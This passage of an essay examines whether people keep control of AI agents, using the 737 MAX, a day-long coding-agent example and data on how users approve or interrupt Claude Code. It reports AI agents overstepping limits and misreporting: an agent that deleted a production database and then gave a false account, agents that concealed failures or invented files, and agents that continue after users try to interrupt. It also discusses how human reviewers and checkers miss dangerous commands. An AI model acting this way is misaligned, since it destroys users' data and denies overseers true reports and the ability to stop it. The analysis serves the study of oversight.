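Shneiderman's own definition of good control requires people to understand what a machine is doing. If the chart measured only the controls a machine provides, regardless of how well people use them, it would miss what went wrong with the 737 MAX. By that standard the pilots had a lot of control, because they had a switch to move the stabilizer, two more to cut its power and a wheel to turn it by hand.

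Whether automation weakens control depends largely on how people exercise it. Doctors who program pacemakers can read the records at a checkup, think about them and change a setting. They do not need to watch every heartbeat or stay ready to pace a heart by hand. More automatic pacing does not reduce this control, and better records make it easier to exercise. People who steer continuously, like a surgeon at a console, also keep much of their practice and know what is happening. Automation weakens control most when people can exercise it only by suddenly taking over from a machine they have been watching.

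Shneiderman's claim therefore holds for many supertools and well-designed appliances, but it is doubtful for machines that need a person to take over in an emergency. Designers of those machines can make failures safe without relying on a person to act quickly, as the FAA required for the 737 MAX. They can also keep people in practice, though this takes time and gives up some of the benefit of automating. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often to keep up their skills.

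Engineers can remove the need for a rescue only in failures they foresee. The day before the Lion Air crash, an extra pilot in the cockpit diagnosed the MCAS problem and saved everyone on board, which nobody had planned for. He was not flying the plane, so he may have had more attention to spare than the two pilots struggling to control it.

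## AI agents: can people still steer them?

Boeing's engineers built MCAS for one job, so they could have worked out beforehand what it should do with a doubtful reading. The developers of an AI agent cannot know what its users will ask for. One user may ask it to plan a trip and another to find a fault in a program, and in both cases the agent chooses the steps itself, sometimes working for hours. Shneiderman calls such systems tools or supertools. These names make it clear who is responsible for the systems, but they poorly describe how people use them on long jobs, because nobody is steering them most of the time.

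### Why agents fit neither kind well

An AI agent on a long job runs unattended, like a dishwasher, but its purpose is open-ended, like a phone camera's. A dishwasher's owner can choose a setting and go out because the machine only washes dishes. A phone camera can photograph anything, but it works only while the photographer is using it. The agent's user can't choose settings for decisions they haven't foreseen, and they aren't there to make those decisions when they come up.

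Some agents are easier to classify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents and grades each by its user's role, from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Six are office products in which people set triggers, actions and limits beforehand. The agent then starts by itself when, for example, an email arrives. An agent that only files invoices this way is effectively an active appliance. The language model behind it could also run a program that suggests the next line while a programmer types. That is a form of autocompletion, which was on Shneiderman's 2021 list of supertools.

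Browser agents, which operate websites for their users, are harder to classify. The Index puts them at levels 4 and 5. Users of two of the five agents cannot easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, separates an agent's autonomy from its capability. Autonomy is how much the agent does without its user's involvement, and capability is how well it performs on tests. A very capable chatbot that answers one question at a time has little autonomy, while a simple script that deletes old files every night has a lot. People therefore give up control by letting a model run for longer, not by using a better one, though they are more willing to let it run when it works well.

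The four questions that helped to place the pain pump have conflicting answers when an agent does a long job. Someone who is watching usually has time to react, since few of an agent's actions are as urgent as an airbag's. Only some of those actions can be reversed. People give a job to an agent precisely because they don't want to steer it, but they have good reasons to steer, since a setting chosen in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon and users often discover part of what they want along the way.

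### A day's work for a coding agent

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to add gift cards to the website, and the job takes a day:

| Time | What the agent does | What the programmer can do | Kind of control |
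|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Receives the request | Describe the goal, and choose which files the agent may change and what needs permission | Set |
| 9:10 | Presents a plan in which gift cards expire after a year | Tell it that the cards should never expire | See, change |
| 9:30 | Edits 40 files and runs tests | Read the log or halt the work | See, stop |
| 12:00 | Asks to install an outside program | Approve or refuse | Stop |
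| 12:15 | Assumes that refunds go to the customer's bank account, and builds on this | Notice the assumption in the log and correct it | See, change |
| 16:00 | Reports that it has finished | Read the edits, try the pages and reject what is wrong | See, change |
| 17:00 | Asks to publish the new pages | Refuse, before any customer sees them | Stop |

The programmer has the most influence at 9:10. In a couple of minutes they settle a question they hadn't thought of when they wrote the request, and the agent hasn't yet built anything that depends on the answer.

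The programmer has the least influence after lunch, when they are in a meeting. Perhaps the shop wants refunds to go back onto the gift card, but the agent has assumed otherwise. The programmer could see the mistake in the log, but they aren't there to read it, and the agent spends nearly four hours writing code that depends on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies such failures. Its categories include agents that carry an early error into later steps, return control only after they have done something consequential, or carry on after their users try to interrupt them.

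Programmers keep earlier versions of their files, so they lose mostly time when they make bad edits. Mistakes on live systems can do much more harm. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit wiped a customer's production database and then gave a false account of the incident. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites this case as an example of the damage an agent can do before anyone notices.

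*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes permission rules for agents that help scientists run large computing jobs. At the "assist" level, the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", it can edit files in the user's project without asking, but must ask before it submits a computing job or changes files anywhere else. At "autopilot", it never asks. The system runs at "approve" by default, and its developers have not moved any type of action to autopilot. The agent must ask before changing files outside the project because, unlike an ordinary appliance, it could otherwise edit its own configuration and change what it has permission to do.

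These rules would stop the gift-card agent from publishing the new pages without approval, but they would not catch the mistake about refunds. Every edit was in a folder the agent was allowed to change. The mistake was about what the shop wanted, and a permission rule can't detect that.

### Shneiderman's control panel

Shneiderman gave his current view of such systems in a keynote on March 23, 2026, at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for information, and described the talk to his Google group a week later. He thinks the word "agent" has "elevated computers to be like a human" and caused many of the misconceptions about them. He wants designers to replace the word and also to change what appears on the screen.

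Shneiderman proposes keeping ChatGPT's text box and adding a panel of visible choices for the goal, style, tone and format of the answer. The panel could contain buttons, menus, check boxes and sliders, and AI would set the defaults and recommend options. Users could then refine the answer by rewording the request or making further selections. The design relies on people recognizing an option more easily than they recall that it exists. Shneiderman says ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about and so are unlikely to request.

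The panel could also help people work out what they want. Someone who pastes in a medical report and asks for a summary might see "questions to ask my doctor" among the goals and realize this would be more useful. With a blank box, the user would have to think of it, or the chatbot would have to guess.

Shneiderman believes that more people would attempt ambitious tasks with such a screen, but he does not report testing this. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) supports his diagnosis.

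They point out that chat screens copy messaging apps, with turns and pauses for "thinking", and that Claude's warning about mistakes appears in the smallest type on the screen. Unlike Shneiderman, who wants the controls to be easy, they would accept a less convenient screen if it made people think about what the system is. For example, it could show animations of how the model produces an answer while the user waits.

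The panel mainly affects the start of a job and the times when the user returns to it. Tone and format hardly matter for the gift-card agent, so a useful panel would instead list the files the agent may change, how much it may spend, and which decisions it should bring back to the programmer. Shneiderman had discussed Ryen White's case for search agents in the talk, and White wrote to him afterwards that control was especially interesting now that AI can take on long, complex tasks. Shneiderman's proposal does not yet cover such tasks.

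### Shah's hammer and Guest's saw

Chirag Shah agrees with Shneiderman on many points. In October 2025, Shah and White published *Agents Are Not Enough*, which defined an agent as an autonomous program that acts on a user's behalf. Two months later, Shah and Lynda Tamine argued that the phrase "human-AI collaboration" misrepresents what happens when people search with AI and hides questions about accountability and labor. At CHIIR in March 2026, Shah presented *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Information Seeking*, which treats AI as a support for learning rather than a way to avoid it.

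In a note to Shah before the conference, Shneiderman wrote that AI is just a tool, or a supertool. Shah agreed that this described what the machines are, but not how they affect people: "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know." Shah blamed companies for deploying the machines as if they had agency, and conceded that "supertool" captured the point well.

The concession does not answer Shah's objection, which applies to supertools too. Calling a system a "supertool" means that a person steers it, but the system can still mislead that person. For example, the owner of a phone with generative zoom chooses every picture and may still get a false idea of what a distant sign said. Shah suggested a more practical next step than a better name, a competition to design a search screen that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt box.

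Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, criticizes the whole idea of a special human-centered kind of AI. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a device seems to do some of a person's mental work, so an abacus and an alarm clock can count. On that definition all AI involves people, and calling some of it human-centered adds nothing. What matters is which of three things the device does to human thinking:

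- Enhancement is beneficial, and people gain skills. An abacus does this for someone doing arithmetic.
- Replacement is neutral, and skills stay as they were. A calculator does this for an adult who can already add.
- Displacement is harmful, and people lose skills or never acquire them. A calculator does this to a child who has not yet learned to add.

The calculator appears twice because its category depends on the person using it as well as the device. This usefully corrects Shneiderman's lists, which classify products without considering who uses them. The same coding agent could save an experienced programmer an afternoon of dull work but prevent a student from learning to program.

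Guest also argues that someone who saws wood does much of the work, while a chatbot's user contributes only the prompt and so loses the chance to learn. This criticism fits a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, but it is too strong for the programmer in the gift-card example, who corrects the plan and checks the result. Researchers can measure how much agent users contribute, and companies have begun to publish figures.

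### How closely people watch their agents

Anthropic's February 2026 report covers Claude Code, its coding agent. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic study. At the time of the report, the program asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all these requests in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

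Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the higher rate does not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. People who have turned off permission requests can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead.

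The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026, before falling somewhat. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Steering therefore depends partly on the agent recognizing when it needs help.

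People supervised agents less on harder tasks. Through the public programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Of the nearly one million actions in the sample, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified all of these actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the work later.

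Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) is less reassuring about the approvals themselves. It compares how people respond when the agent presents a plan with how they respond when it asks about a single action. It also reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests, without knowing what the study was measuring.

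| What people saw | Who saw it | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Claude Code users | 39% |
| An ordinary permission request | Claude Code users | 3% |
| A clearly dangerous command | Paid testers | 13.6% |

Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the 3% figure is not bad in itself. The experiment is better evidence of inattention, because testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

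As a rough example, suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous action is about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions reduces the chance that one gets through to about 16%, while a checker that catches 89% reduces it to about 2%.

Anthropic sells the checker and benefits when customers let its agent run for longer, so it had a reason to publish this comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with code they care about. But the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these two factors to explain fully. Anthropic made the checker the default for individual and team customers in August, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

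If people approve requests without reading them, their agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes checking for this by measuring how quickly reviewers respond, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice bad proposals that the company has planted and made harmless. Without measurements like these, an agent that asks permission 200 times a day would appear on Shneiderman's chart to give its user a lot of control, even if the user reads none of the requests.

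According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, people also remain involved in AI research, although parts of it are becoming automated. The report found no significant speed-up in the research as a whole.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the finding about speed, but it is consistent with the finding that people remain involved. Engineers can steer the work and still finish it much faster with AI, as Shneiderman expects of a supertool.

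### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues think the situation will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer." Developers can't test everything an agent might do, so someone has to judge its actions as it works. That takes attention and knowledge of the subject, but people who use agents practice the work less and get used to approving the agent's actions. They then supervise less well, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

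Training could make the problem worse. Companies often train their models on signs of user satisfaction. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users will then find it even easier to approve without thinking, although nobody at the company intended this.

The paper is a position paper with no new experiment. It draws on several kinds of evidence:

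- Decades of research on automation found that people lose skills and awareness when machines do most of a job.
- Studies of chatbots found that users took a fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.
- A study of experienced developers found that they assumed a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- Developers have described reviewing an agent's work as stultifying.
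- An EEG study, which recorded electrical activity in the brain, found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

This is good evidence that people often supervise AI badly, but weaker evidence that supervising agents causes people's abilities to decline. The EEG study was about writing essays, and people can use less of their brain for a task without losing the ability to do it. Anthropic's testers did get worse within a session, but that looks like tiredness or habit, which a break might cure. The Polish study of colonoscopy is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues need, though those doctors were not supervising agents. A convincing test would follow programmers for a year or more and periodically check how well they found faults in code without AI.

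Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, whereas a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, and that agents' abilities are changing faster than people can adjust. They partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session.

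Their remedies therefore involve employers as well as designers. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related changes as a batch. Employers could plant known errors to check whether reviewers notice them, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure whoever approves the work does not benefit from approving it.

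Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how attentively people review is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Companies are most likely to accept these drawbacks where a mistake would be very expensive.

### Which design rules carry over

Interlocks carry over best because they don't depend on anyone's attention. If the gift-card agent has no password for the shop's live database, it can't delete the data, however tired the programmer is. An automatic checker such as Anthropic's is a weaker interlock because, unlike the lock that keeps the oven door shut above 600°F, it has to judge whether a command is dangerous. In the experiment, it let 11% of the dangerous commands through. A sensible designer would use fixed blocks for the worst actions and a checker for the rest.

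Reversibility also applies to agents, but designers have to build it in. An agent can work on a copy of a website or leave an email as a draft, so a person can discard a mistake. Sending the email or publishing the site should be a separate step. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners cared whether they could undo an agent's action and whether it matched what they had wanted, as well as whether the agent had permission.

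Audit trails are as useful for agents as for aircraft if they record what the agent did, not only what it reported. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or made up files, and recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw log. But a log of a day's work is too long for most people to read, so reviewers will probably need software to find the important parts.

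The rule about stopping is easy to follow, but not every company documents that it follows the rule. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of its 30 agents. Users could not easily steer five of the 30 once they were running. A stop button is also much less useful when nobody is watching, as with the gift-card agent.

Settings chosen in advance work less well for agents than for appliances. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote their own rules for an agent with people who approved its actions as they came up. Overreach means doing more than the user had authorized. In the first sample, of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). When a permission request showed them an overreaching action, they approved it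 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the other group.

Only 16 of those 94 people wrote rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. The result is awkward for Shneiderman because an appliance's owner controls it mainly through its settings. It does not count against limits that specialists write and test, such as those on hospital pain pumps.

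AI agents are not predictable in the sense Shneiderman used in the 1990s. An agent can take different steps on different days for the same request, and a new version of the model may behave differently again. Designers can make the agent's limits predictable, so that a user knows it will never spend more than $50, but they can't make its steps within those limits predictable.

Asking for approval before every action fails too, even though it seems to give people the most control. Agents should ask less often, about things that people have reason to think about. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, which suggests that they pay more attention when a decision concerns what they want. The gift-card agent should have asked about refunds at 12:15 and run most of its commands without asking the programmer. An agent may not follow its plan, so someone still has to compare the finished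 work with the plan.

### Automation as a choice

Some of these difficulties come from building agents to finish jobs alone. Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and Arvind Narayanan, who writes the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026) that this is a choice. They think most of the AI industry assumes the technology naturally leads to replacing human labor. In their view, it could develop in several directions, including ones that make people and teams more capable. They do not oppose all automation, but think it gets too much of the research effort.

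One of their proposals is to build "white box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. To show why this matters, they imagine coding agents that produce only finished programs in machine code, which people can run but can hardly read. The shop's programmer could then test the gift cards but could not find the line that sends refunds to the wrong place. Real coding agents write code that people can read, partly because developers trained them on public archives that record how programmers built software step by step. Law and medicine have no comparable public archives, so agents there are more likely to deliver an answer without a usable record of how they reached it.

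Unger and Narayanan also want faster agents. They point out that talking to someone who left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question would be more like delegating than having a conversation. An agent that finished each part of the gift-card job in seconds could show the programmer a working page, take a correction and continue. That would bring back the rapid, incremental steps of Shneiderman's rules and make the agent much more like a supertool.

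Neither improvement guarantees that people will stay involved. Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already collecting records of how employees work to automate their jobs, and the same records could train white box agents. A faster agent could also finish the whole job before anyone looked at it. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, which suggests that many users want this. Even when designers make an agent easy to steer, employers have to give people time to steer it.
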